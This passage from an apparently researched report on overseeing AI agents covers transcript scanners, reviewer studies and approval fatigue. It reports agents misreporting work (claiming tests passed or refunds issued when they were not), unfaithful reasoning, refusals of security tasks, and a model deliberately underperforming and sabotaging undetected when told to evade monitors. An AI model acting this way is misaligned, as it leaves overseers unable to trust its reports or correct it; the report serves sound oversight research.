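Three features from these displays seem worth keeping. The first is a link from each claim to its evidence. Everyone who tried the Magentic-UI redesign used its highlights, and one person had struggled to find a small detail in a crowded screenshot without them. But the agent's screenshots show only what the agent looked at. Participants also valued links to the live websites, where they could look for what the agent had missed. For a refund, the equivalent would be links to the payment service's record and the full policy.

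Stated assumptions are also useful. In the test of the three summaries, two people used them to find errors, and participants praised them in both that study and the next. However, a short list can mean either that the agent assumed very little or that the software missed what it assumed. Two participants worried about this when they saw few assumptions or none.

A display should also mark information that the agent looked for and didn't find. One participant ranked the specification display first because it did this, while the flowchart and the citation display had made the agent seem confident when it had no grounds to be. "Child's price not found, estimate used" would have been a much better label for the aquarium total than a tick. A display can only mark information the agent tried to find, so exposing a search the agent never made would take a separate list of what the task requires.

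None of these studies measured each feature's separate effect, and their samples were too small to detect moderate improvements. People caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with each version of Magentic-UI. An experiment would need about 140 judgements of wrong answers per display to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 70%. A better procedure might help more than a better display, as AAR/AI did for people reviewing a game, but none of these studies gave people reviewing an agent's log a set of questions to work through.

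The participants also had more reason to be suspicious than most reviewers do. Half or more of the Magentic-UI answers they judged were wrong, and they knew their job was to say which. A reviewer of a refund agent that errs 2% of the time would see 49 correct runs for every faulty one. In interviews Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, one person described checking a system's work at first, then leaving it alone once it seemed to be doing well. An hour in a laboratory is too short to show how much people's checking declines. A fairer test would give people several hundred runs over a few weeks, nearly all of them correct, and count how many planted faults they still caught at the end.

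## What analyses of agent transcripts show

One reviewer in these experiments trusted a log that didn't match the shopping cart. Studies with a dozen participants are too small to show how often such mismatches occur, but researchers with stored transcripts can compare what agents wrote with what they did in thousands of runs. Some researchers have also built software that scans the transcripts and selects runs for people to check.

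### Plans, actions and closing reports

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared three records from each run: the plan the agent stated, the tool calls it made and its closing report. The agent writes the plan and the report, while the software around it logs each tool call as it happens. Their data came from SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The collection includes 355,942 tool calls, and 83% of the sessions used Anthropic's Claude Code.

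The researchers sorted planned steps, tool calls and reported actions into six types, such as reading a file, writing a file or running a command. A language model extracted the planned steps and reported actions from the agents' text. Fixed rules matched reported actions to tool calls where possible, and the model judged the rest.

On average, 90.6% of the tool calls matched no claim in the report. The researchers also gave a model only the report and asked it to list the agent's actions. The lists had an average F1 score of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. F1 combines the share of listed actions that were correct with the share of the agent's actions that were listed.

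Both figures are low largely because reports are much shorter than sessions. The median session had 59 tool calls, and the median report made four claims. Each claim could match only one call, so four claims could cover at most 7% of 59 calls, however honest the agent was. "Updated all the tests" would count as one action even if it truthfully described twenty. A reader who listed four actions, all correct, would score only 0.13. So although the figures show that nobody can reconstruct a run from its report, they aren't evidence that agents conceal things.

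The second question was whether reports drift towards the plan when the agent does something else. The researchers measured how far a run departed from its plan like this:

Divergence = 1 − (planned steps that happened, in order ÷ all planned steps)

They then took the share of the report's steps that appeared in order in the plan and subtracted the share that appeared in order in the log. A positive result means that the report resembles the plan more than what the agent did. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but never runs the tests, so divergence is 0.33. If it reports that it edited the file and ran the tests, both steps are in the plan and one is in the log, so the result is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

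Agents dropped an average of 28% of their planned steps. In the 2,327 sessions with all three records, reports didn't generally favour the plan (the median was zero). But the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan (rank correlation 0.55).

Part of that correlation is built into the measures. The result can be positive only if the agent departed from the plan, because when every planned step happens in order, anything the report shares with the plan it also shares with the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich controlled for the lengths of the three records, but that doesn't remove the problem. Repeating the analysis with reports swapped between sessions would show how much of the correlation appears anyway.

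The individual cases in these analyses are more convincing. One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had searched the test files but never run them. Another claimed to have created a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) when it had only inspected existing checks.

The researchers also published a check that their model failed. They judged 99 claims by hand and found support in the log for 36, while the model marked 66 as supported. They therefore draw no conclusions from the model's estimate that 35% of all claims were unsupported. The true share may well be higher, since the model marked too many claims as supported.

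Departing from the plan didn't predict whether the developer later changed the agent's code. A turn navigator should therefore mark a change of plan as worth checking, not as a fault. These findings all come from coding, mostly from one agent, so refund agents may behave differently.

### How often the report is wrong

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from the same collection by hand and found that 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support. One researcher labelled the reports and another verified the labels. An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false, so the share of reports with a false claim is probably lower.

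They also studied 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. The others misdescribed a result, credited it to the wrong file or version, or gave a faulty technical explanation. Users had noticed all of these problems, so the mix could differ among unnoticed ones.

In one case, an agent had to update a pull request. It merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the work to the project's server and reported "Done." But it had pushed to the wrong branch, so the pull request didn't change. In another case, the agent reported that its fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had tested the previous version.

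A display that links each claim to its evidence handles these cases poorly because the evidence was real. A reviewer who clicked on "Done" would have found a successful push. The link has to show which object and version the evidence belongs to. For the refund agent, "refund issued" should open a payment record that shows the order number, since a successful payment on someone else's order would otherwise look the same.

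### What reasoning text is worth

A reviewer who distrusts the report might turn to the reasoning text. To test whether this text reveals what influenced an answer, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint, such as a note that an expert favours answer B. If the model picks B only when the note is there, the note influenced it, and faithful reasoning would mention it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Anthropic in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often failed this test. For some kinds of hint, the reasoning was faithful only 25% of the time.

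It also cites a companion study of 12 open-weight reasoning models, in which words related to the hint appeared in 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. A keyword search doesn't distinguish admitting to following the hint from merely mentioning it, so 87.5% may overstate how often the reasoning admitted it. *Lie to Me* (2026) shows how much results depend on the classifier, since one rated 69.7% of cases faithful and another rated 82.6%.

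Newer models may reveal less in their reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, acknowledges that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. In tests that pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's technical documentation, which calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

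OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. In its other tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol did. OpenAI also found no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning. The company was testing its own product, although the admission is against its interest.

Reasoning text that looks fine is therefore weak evidence that a run is sound. There is still good reason to display it, because it can reveal some problems even if it hides others. In the refund run, for example, only the reasoning text shows that the agent counted from delivery. OpenAI continues to monitor its models' reasoning but also wants auditing methods that don't depend on it.

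A navigator could place the reasoning below the tool calls and results, under a label such as "text the model wrote before acting". The navigator shouldn't put a tick beside a sentence like "I have verified the dates" unless the log records that check.

*Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) describes a program that flags answers that don't follow from the reasoning before them. The program doesn't check whether the facts are right or what happened inside the model. The refund run would pass because "eligible" is consistent with "28 days".

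### Asking the system that changed

Reviewers can more easily establish whether a payment happened, provided they check with the payment service. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' closing messages with the final state of a database in tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Agents from eight model families failed 1,730 of 9,876 attempts. In 616 of those failures (36%), the agent told the customer that it had completed the task. One agent announced a $686 refund that wasn't in the database.

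GPT-5.2 made such false claims in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. In these runs, Qwen produced long reasoning about why the action should have worked but didn't check whether it had. Advani identified false claims by searching for phrases such as "has been processed". A hand check of 200 cases agreed with 91.5% of the labels.

In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, only 3% of failures ended in a false claim. This fits the idea that agents make fewer false claims when their results can be checked. But telecom is only one set of tasks and may differ from the rest in other ways, and Advani treats the explanation as a hypothesis.

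Language models that read the transcripts were poor at spotting the false claims. Advani scored these judges by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5. None of the five judge models scored above 0.65 with any of the prompts tested, even when given the full task specification. They also rated agents that admitted failure as more suspicious than agents that falsely claimed success. The judges dated from 2024 and 2025, so current models may do better, but a confident message could easily mislead human reviewers too.

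A display should therefore get the record of each state change from the system that changed and show it beside the agent's account. For the refund, it should show the amount, time and order number recorded by the payment service. If the display can't reach the service, it should show "not confirmed" rather than rely on the agent's account.

### What the recording leaves out

A trace may not contain everything a reviewer needs. Only 670 of the 5,851 sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied (11.5%) contained any separate reasoning text. The median length of that text was 40 characters, so it was probably a summary of the reasoning. The researchers also wanted to include agents that operate phone apps, but one collection they considered stored only each action's type and screen coordinates, with none of the agent's words.

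An empty reasoning panel can mean that the model wrote nothing, that its provider withheld the text or that the shop's software didn't save it. The viewer should show which, if that information is available. Privacy settings can also leave gaps. If the shop keeps the names and times of tool calls but drops their arguments, the trace of the double refund shows two payments but not whether they went to the same customer. The shop could instead hide the customer's name and keep the order number and amount.

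Agents can also create gaps. In a case from Yang and colleagues, an agent ran a program that checks code for mistakes but kept only the output lines containing "Checked". The one remaining line listed 236 files checked and no fixes applied. The agent concluded "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error and showed that the same line can appear alongside error messages. The trace correctly stored the output the agent saw, but that output was incomplete. A viewer could mark any result that the agent had filtered or cut short.

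Transcript collections can also omit whole runs. Developers chose to contribute their sessions to SWE-chat, and sessions may have left no log if the developers abandoned the results. A dashboard built only on saved, completed runs could make an agent look more reliable than it is.

### From TRAIL to Inspect Scout

Nobody can check thousands of runs against outside records by hand, so developers use scanners. A scanner is any program that looks for patterns in traces, from a keyword search to a language model with detailed instructions.

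In early tests, language models were poor at finding errors in agent transcripts. For *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), four experts marked 841 errors in 148 traces of agents that searched the web or repaired software. Language models then tried to find these errors, and they got credit on the main measure only when both the location and the type were right. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%. Some traces were too long for the models to read in full. The researchers provoked some of the errors by giving the software agent extra restrictions, so the mix of errors isn't entirely natural.

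*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) tested a newer method on the same traces. The 11% is a result for models from early 2025, and more recent models can do well on narrower tasks. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that checks each claim in a report against the trace. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model with a one-line request caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. A scanner's design evidently has a large effect on how well it works.

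*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest guide to analysing agent transcripts. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI testing organisation METR and several other bodies. CAISI contributed lessons from its search for agents that cheat on tests, according to its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*. The guide uses Inspect Scout, free software from the UK institute and the developer Meridian Labs.

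In the guide's running example, agents did worse than expected on a set of computer-security tasks. The researchers first put the logs into a common format and removed incomplete runs. Removing incomplete runs makes sense when comparing test scores, but a shop should keep them, because an agent may have issued a refund just before it crashed.

The researchers read some transcripts before building anything and found that agents sometimes refused the work as too dangerous. Searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" missed refusals that used other words, so they had a language model sort transcripts into four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and persistent refusal. The first version of this grader sometimes continued the security task instead of grading, so they stated in its instructions that its job was to grade.

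Dubois and colleagues also recommend asking the scanner for an explanation before the grade and for the passage that supports the grade, because scanners sometimes report content that isn't in the trace. Long traces may need splitting, and the scanner needs information that the trace doesn't contain, such as a task's intended solution.

The next step is to compare the scanner's results with human labels. The sample should cover every category and include runs the scanner didn't flag, and ideally the labellers can't see the scanner's results. The developer has to repeat the whole test after changing the scanner's model.

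In the example, the scanner agreed almost perfectly with the labels on whether the agent had refused, with an F1 of 0.998 on 400 samples. This result is less convincing than it looks because a single researcher supplied the labels, and the team adjusted a definition after looking at the results, then tested the scanner on the same samples again. Refusals are also fairly easy to recognise, and the guide names the scanner's model as GPT-5 in one sentence and Sonnet 4 in the next.

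### Scanners on harder problems

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, tried Scout on harder questions. They looked for flaws in the tests that agents take, such as an answer left lying around in the files. People labelled 742 transcripts, and the researchers adjusted the results to represent the full collection:

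| Flaw | Scanner's model | Flawed runs caught | Sound runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent could guess the answer | GPT-5.4 | 93% | 14% |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 6% |
| Agent had access to the answer | GPT-5.4 | 70% | 16% |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 5% |
| Tools were broken | GPT-5.4 | 74% | 11% |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 17% | 8% |
| Required answer format was unclear | GPT-5.4 | 25% | 3% |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 45% | 11% |

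Flawed runs were rare, so some of these figures are very uncertain. For example, the 74% has a 95% interval from 42% to 100%. The people labelling the transcripts could also see the scanners' output, which may have made the agreement look better than it was.

Many false alarms came from missing context. One test deliberately leaves out software that the agent has to install, and the scanners reported this as a fault. Another requires agents to break into systems, so the scanners flagged almost every run for access to forbidden information. A refund scanner would make a similar mistake if it had no information about a holiday extension to the 30-day limit.

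A simpler program can sometimes replace the language model as a judge. Advani trained one on word patterns, and it reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. When it flagged 10% of runs, it caught 72% of false successes, against 13% for the best language-model judge. The program looks better, but these figures exaggerate its lead. The published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs in the program's test and about 45% in the judge's, so even a perfect judge that flagged only 10% of runs could have caught no more than about 22% of them. The program's AUROC also fell to between 0.66 and 0.70 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse.

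### What to show about a flag

Suppose that the shop's agent completes 10,000 runs, of which 20 are faulty. A scanner catches 80% of the faulty runs and wrongly flags 2% of the others:

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 200 | 216 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 9,780 | 9,784 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

Only 16 of the 216 flags are real, or about one in 14, but the scanner still saves a lot of work. At four minutes per run, reading the flagged runs takes about 14 hours, compared with 667 hours for all the runs.

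The example also assumes an 80% catch rate with 2% false alarms, a combination that none of the scanners Mohl and colleagues tested achieved. With GPT-5.4's rates on broken tools, the shop would get about 1,100 flags, of which 15 would be real.

A detector that is precise in a test can be less precise in use if unfaithful claims are rarer there. In a test where about a fifth of the claims were unfaithful, 91% of the flags from Yang and colleagues' detector were correct. If only one claim in 500 were unfaithful, about 7% of its flags would be correct. The detector also wrongly flagged 2.2% of the faithful claims. Reports in the test contained about six claims each, so roughly 12% of entirely faithful reports would get at least one flag, if the errors are independent.

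The reviewer therefore needs to see how often such flags have been correct in the shop's own runs. A red mark alone suggests that the run is probably faulty, but the odds here are 13 to 1 against it. Showing the odds isn't enough, though, because someone who has just dismissed 13 false alarms may dismiss the next flag without looking.

Each flag should include the suspected fault, the rule that the scanner applied and the exact passage. A flag such as "Possible late refund: request dated 34 days after purchase, turn 2" takes seconds to check. *Transect* (2026) describes a tool built on Scout that turns a long transcript into an outline of the agent's activities, with links to the source. A second model can review and revise some of the tool's labels. The person reviewing the transcript should see both versions of any revised label, because disagreement between models is a reason to look more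 closely.

The reviewer also needs to know what information the scanner lacked, such as the payment service's record, and which version of the scanner raised the flag, because a new version can change the numbers, just as a new grader can.

A correct flag doesn't help if the reviewer then wrongly clears the run. In the last Magentic-UI study, people caught 54% of wrong answers. If the shop's reviewers caught the same share of the 16 faulty runs they see, they would find about nine of the original 20. A flag that points to the right passage should help, but the scanner studies cited here measured agreement with labels, not what reviewers did with the flags.

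### Sampling the runs without flags

A team that checks only flagged runs will learn that 16 flags were right, but not that the scanner missed four faulty runs. To estimate the scanner's 80% catch rate, someone also has to read a random sample of the 9,784 unflagged runs.

Suppose a reviewer reads 500 of the unflagged runs and finds one faulty run. Each run in the sample represents about 20 unflagged runs, so the best estimate is that the scanner missed 20 faulty runs. Its estimated catch rate is then 16 out of 36, or 44%, when the true rate is 80%. Finding one faulty run in 500 is consistent with anywhere from one to about 109 missed runs, so the dashboard should show that range with the estimate. Mohl and colleagues used the same kind of weighting and aimed to check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged runs for each test.

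Random sampling is a poor way to find the last few faulty runs. The reviewer would have to read about 5,150 runs, more than half of the unflagged runs, to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the four.

A random sample is much better at exposing a kind of fault that the scanner doesn't detect. Suppose the shop's scanner looks for double payments, and the agent also wrongly counts from the delivery date in 3% of the unflagged runs. A random sample of 300 unflagged runs would contain about nine with the date error, and the chance of it containing none is about 1 in 9,000. Hodoscope, which looks for unusual actions, would probably miss a wrong date.

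The shop can add a second sample of runs in which a mistake would be expensive, such as refunds above $500. It should keep the two samples separate when it estimates the catch rate, because large refunds may go wrong more or less often than the rest.

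## Studies of people supervising agents at work

A person still has to read the runs that a scanner flags and a sample of those it doesn't. At work, that person usually has other things to do and no researcher waiting for a verdict. Recent fieldwork, interviews and usage records show how these reviewers check an agent's work.

### A right answer by the wrong method

Passi and Singh did their fieldwork with a team that tests whether agents can do ordinary jobs in a computational biology laboratory. In one test, the agent received data from a video of fruit flies near a small light that switched on and off. It had to compare how fast the flies moved with the light on and off. The laboratory usually calculates the averages for each fly and then averages across the flies.

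The agent's figures fell within the test's tolerance, so the run would have passed a check of the output alone. When the team reviewed the steps, they found that the agent had used a single fly with plenty of data to represent the whole group, and that this fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

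Suppose three flies move at 6, 10 and 14 millimetres per second. Their average speed is 10, so an agent that uses only the second fly's speed gets the right answer. If the next three move at 6, 7 and 14, the average is 9, but the agent's answer is 7. Using only one fly also leaves out how much the flies differ, which a biologist needs to know before concluding that the light had an effect.

The agent had in effect copied one fly's data to represent the others. Plotting a line for each fly probably would have exposed this, since all the lines would have lain on top of each other, but counting the flies in the output might not have.

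### What an overseer needs

Passi and Singh name four conditions for effective oversight. A supervisor must know what the agent can and can't do, observe its actions, control what it may do, and intervene before a failure causes harm. For the refund agent, a supervisor might need to know that it sometimes confuses dates, see which date it used, be able to require approval for each payment, and have time to stop the $80 payment.

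Intervention depends on the other conditions, because a pause button is little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. Yet the builders of the agents that Passi and Singh observed had concentrated on ways to intervene, perhaps because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. The person who clicks on the prompt can then be blamed for a failure they had no real chance to prevent, a position researchers call a moral crumple zone.

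Controlling an agent closely also has drawbacks. The laboratory team argued about how much of the method to include in the agent's instructions. Telling the agent to "average each fly first" might have prevented the shortcut, but a scientist who has to write down every step gains little by delegating the work. Detailed instructions would also have spoiled this team's test, which was meant to show whether the agent could choose a sound method itself.

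### Cues a person can act on

Passi and Singh argue that displays should aim for "actionable, not exhaustive" transparency, because nobody can follow everything an agent does. They want a display to first show the few signs that would make a knowledgeable person step in.

Their best example is a plot that Ryo used for another task, in which the agent had to label each moment of a fly's walk as stance (leg on the ground) or swing (leg in the air). The plot traced the tips of the left and right front legs in different colours. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. Ryo can see at a glance whether the lines alternate, and if they don't, something went wrong earlier in the analysis.

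Another plot showed the leg's speed with a dotted line at the cutoff of 20. The leg counted as planted below the cutoff and moving above it. Labeling the steps with a trained classifier could also have been valid, but Ryo could see the cutoff and check it against the signal.

Some errors don't show up in the plots. The programming language Python counts video frames from zero, while MATLAB counts from one. An agent that passes data between them without correcting for this can shift every label by one frame. The code still runs and the plot still looks plausible, so a reviewer would need another check, such as comparing a few labels with the video.

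The main weakness of selective display is that a cue reveals only the faults its designer expected. There was no cue for the single fly, and the team found it only by going through the agent's steps. Reviewers therefore still need access to the full record, and Passi and Singh recommend letting users click on part of an output to see the steps behind it. For the refund agent, the leading cue could be a small timeline showing the purchase, the delivery, the request and the end of the 30 days, so that a refund for a late request would be hard to overlook.

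One laboratory can show that an agent can pass a test by a bad method and how an expert finds out, but not how often this happens. Ryo's team also had unusual advantages, because they design tests and knew what method to expect. An ordinary scientist might have accepted the fly result. The team didn't watch agents live, so the plots suggest what a live display could contain but are not evidence that people would respond to it in time. Comparing reviewers who have a few cues with reviewers who have the whole log would test the argument for fewer cues.

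### How developers check their agents

Software developers probably have the most experience supervising agents. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Twelve of them used agents every day.

Participants supervised agents mostly before and after a run. Beforehand, they limited what the agent could do, wrote standing instructions, agreed on a plan with it and split large tasks into small ones. Afterwards, they reviewed the output. They rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never set out to read its reasoning text. Some noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run.

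Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that watching the agents seemed unnecessary because small tasks finished quickly. If so, not watching could be riskier with the longer tasks people have since given agents.

Correcting an agent partway through a task was also unreliable. One developer said that new directions didn't get an agent back on track, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. Saved points like AGDebugger's would reduce the work lost by restarting. After each fix, developers had to review all the code again because the agent might have changed something else. A comparison viewer could help by showing what had changed since they last approved the code.

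How carefully they reviewed depended on what was at stake. One developer read and approved every line that went into a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. To save time, many used shortcuts, and the refund run shows how each could fail:

| What developers relied on | How it could fail for the refund |
|---|---|
| The agent followed its plan | The plan says "check eligibility", and the agent does so with the wrong date |
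| The tests passed | The tests check that the payment went through, not that it was due |
| Nothing looked wrong on a quick read | "28 days" looks normal under a 30-day limit |
| The agent probably knows unfamiliar material better | A new employee doesn't know which date the policy means |

The first two shortcuts are risky because Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents often drop planned steps, and the automatic checks missed the silent faults in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. The shortcuts may still be reasonable for low-stakes, reversible work. Dhanorkar and colleagues see them as necessary adaptations to having more material than anyone could read, rather than as laziness.

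One developer gave the same request to two different agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is good evidence if the agents' errors are independent, because two agents that are each wrong 10% of the time would both be wrong only 1% of the time. But two agents could easily make the same mistake about an ambiguous policy, and then their agreement would be weak evidence that they are right.

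Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Passi co-wrote both this study and the one about the laboratory, so the two aren't fully independent. The interviews record what people said they did, and they may be more or less careful in practice.

### Four engineers and a spreadsheet

In a smaller study, *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four software engineers do the same task with a coding agent called Cline. The agent had to write a program that found a particular sheet among several Excel files and copied data from it into a new file. The engineers had no time limit.

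All four concentrated at the start, when they read the request and the agent's plan. The agent filled the screen with text as it worked, and two of them looked away from the laptop. One said, "I'm not reading all of that". At the end they paid more attention to the Excel file than to the code. The engineer who noticed that the output was inconsistent gave the agent clearer instructions until the result was right.

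In a survey immediately afterwards, none of the four engineers could say how many functions (separate blocks of code) the program contained, and only two could explain what the first one did. This shows that they hadn't studied the code. But a person can find a serious mistake without counting functions, and Catalan and colleagues didn't plant any faults in the code.

The drop in attention is also hard to interpret. The agent asked questions during planning and then worked alone, so the engineers had less to do. The study had four people, one task and no comparison group, so it can't show whether the engineers were bored or sensibly decided to wait for the result. But the pattern matches the interviews, in which developers put their effort into the plan and the output and paid little attention to the steps in between.

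### Automation bias and vigilance

Psychologists studied similar lapses long before there were AI agents. Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own checking. In simulated flight tasks in the 1990s, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people with an imperfect aid missed events it failed to report and followed its wrong advice even when their instruments contradicted it.

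People get worse at catching rare events the longer they watch for them, an effect called vigilance decline. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial in equal steps and report the occasional double step. They missed more of these after the first half hour.

Automation bias and vigilance decline need different remedies. A supervisor who trusts the agent too much might benefit from seeing its past mistakes, while one whose attention has faded might need a break or fewer things to check. The two problems are hard to tell apart from the outside because both supervisors click "approve". Dhanorkar and colleagues saw signs of automation bias when developers worked with unfamiliar code. One developer admitted they had to trust the model about a software library they had never used. Testing for vigilance decline requires records of many consecutive decisions, which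 Anthropic has published.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's models, including sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. By default at the time, users had to approve each of the agent's actions, but they could switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%.

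Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around 10 sessions did so in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. (A turn here is everything the agent does before it stops or the user stops it, so it may include many tool calls.)

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy as users gain experience, from checking each action before it happens to letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs attention.

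The figures are also consistent with growing complacency. People may automate approval because they are tired of the prompts, and interrupt more because they give the agent harder work that goes wrong more often. Anthropic mentions harder tasks as a possible explanation for the interruptions, and notes that the default settings make new users more likely to approve actions manually.

To choose between these readings, we would need to know how many mistakes the agents made. Suppose a new user's agent goes wrong in 10 of 100 turns, and the user interrupts 5 of them, catching half the mistakes. An experienced user interrupts 9 turns, all for real mistakes. If the agent went wrong in 12 turns, this user caught 75% of the mistakes, but if it went wrong in 30, they caught only 30%. Anthropic's data include the interruptions but not the mistakes that nobody interrupted.

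Users often interrupted for reasons other than correcting the agent. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Claude, Anthropic's own model, classified the reasons.

The people at each end of the curve may also differ. The data cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start, while people who disliked it may have stopped using the product. Anthropic also reports the two trends as separate averages, which don't show whether the people who automated approval were the ones who interrupted more.

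Anthropic employees intervened 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is another reason not to treat the number of interruptions as a measure of good supervision.

A fairer test would randomly assign consenting users to manual or automatic approval, plant harmless faults in their sessions, and count how many each group stopped in time.

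Supervision also depends on when the agent stops by itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often did so to offer a choice between approaches. Asking "Does the 30-day period start at purchase or delivery?" would have solved the refund problem before any money moved, but an agent won't ask if it doesn't recognise that it is making an assumption.

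Anthropic examined nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents outside Claude Code. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, but the true figures may be lower because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. About 8,000 of the calls (0.8%) appeared irreversible, and the average rate of human involvement is weak evidence of whether anyone checked those actions in time.

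### When people approve almost everything

Anthropic calls the effect of constant prompts "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Doolpa's *Anthropic Launches Claude Code Auto Mode* (March 2026) reported that developers approved 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported 97%. The two figures may come from different samples, so they don't show that the rate has risen.

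A 97% approval rate for commands doesn't prove that users had stopped reading them. Most of the commands were probably safe, and if 3% were dangerous, users who refused exactly those would have approved 97%. The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, which is more telling. They may have looked at plans more carefully, although people also reject a plan simply to improve it.

To find out whether people were reading, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew that somebody was evaluating them but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm. Anthropic also ran the same commands past its "auto mode", software that decides whether to allow each action. The published totals give this breakdown:

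| | Software blocked it | Software allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the software caught 89%. If both had checked every command, together they would have caught 943 dangerous ones, only six more than the software alone.

The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like a decline in vigilance, but it could also reflect which people reached the 50th prompt, since those who approve prompts without reading them get there sooner. Randomizing when the dangerous command appeared wouldn't fully remove this problem if some people saw far more prompts than others.

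Anthropic had a stake in the result, because it used the study to justify making auto mode the default for most of its plans in August. The testers worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. The comparison also leaves out how often auto mode blocks safe commands, which a buyer would need to know.

Anthropic's figures from real sessions show a difference in the same direction. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode. These figures are harder to interpret because a model graded the harm, people who chose auto mode may have given their agents different work, and flagged sessions aren't typical.

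Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every few steps. But he points out that auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent tests of how it handles prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. For a refund agent, that could mean a payment account with a low daily limit, which applies even when the supervisor isn't watching.

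If the testers were at all typical, users who stop approving each action give up less protection than it seems, though that doesn't show that their interruptions make up for what they lose. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its study doesn't show how well people would review these changes if they were prompted only once a week. They might read a rare prompt more carefully, or they might have grown used to the software catching everything.

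### How many runs a person can read

Reading time limits how many runs a supervisor can review, even without fatigue. The 7,230-word log in which five agents discussed the birthplaces of US presidents would take about 30 minutes to read, at an assumed 240 words a minute. Someone who read logs of that length for six hours in a day would finish 12. If the agents completed 1,000 such runs that day, that person would have read 1.2% of them, and it would take more than 80 other people to read the rest that day.

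If 2% of runs are faulty, a random sample of twelve also has only about a 22% chance of including a faulty one. The reader would still have to recognise the fault, and the time estimate doesn't include opening the payment records or checking a source.

If a better display cut each log to 600 words, the same person could read a run in two and a half minutes and cover 144 runs, or 14.4%. This assumes that the display keeps the words that matter. Software that selects suspicious runs would help the reader use the time better, but it would miss some of them.

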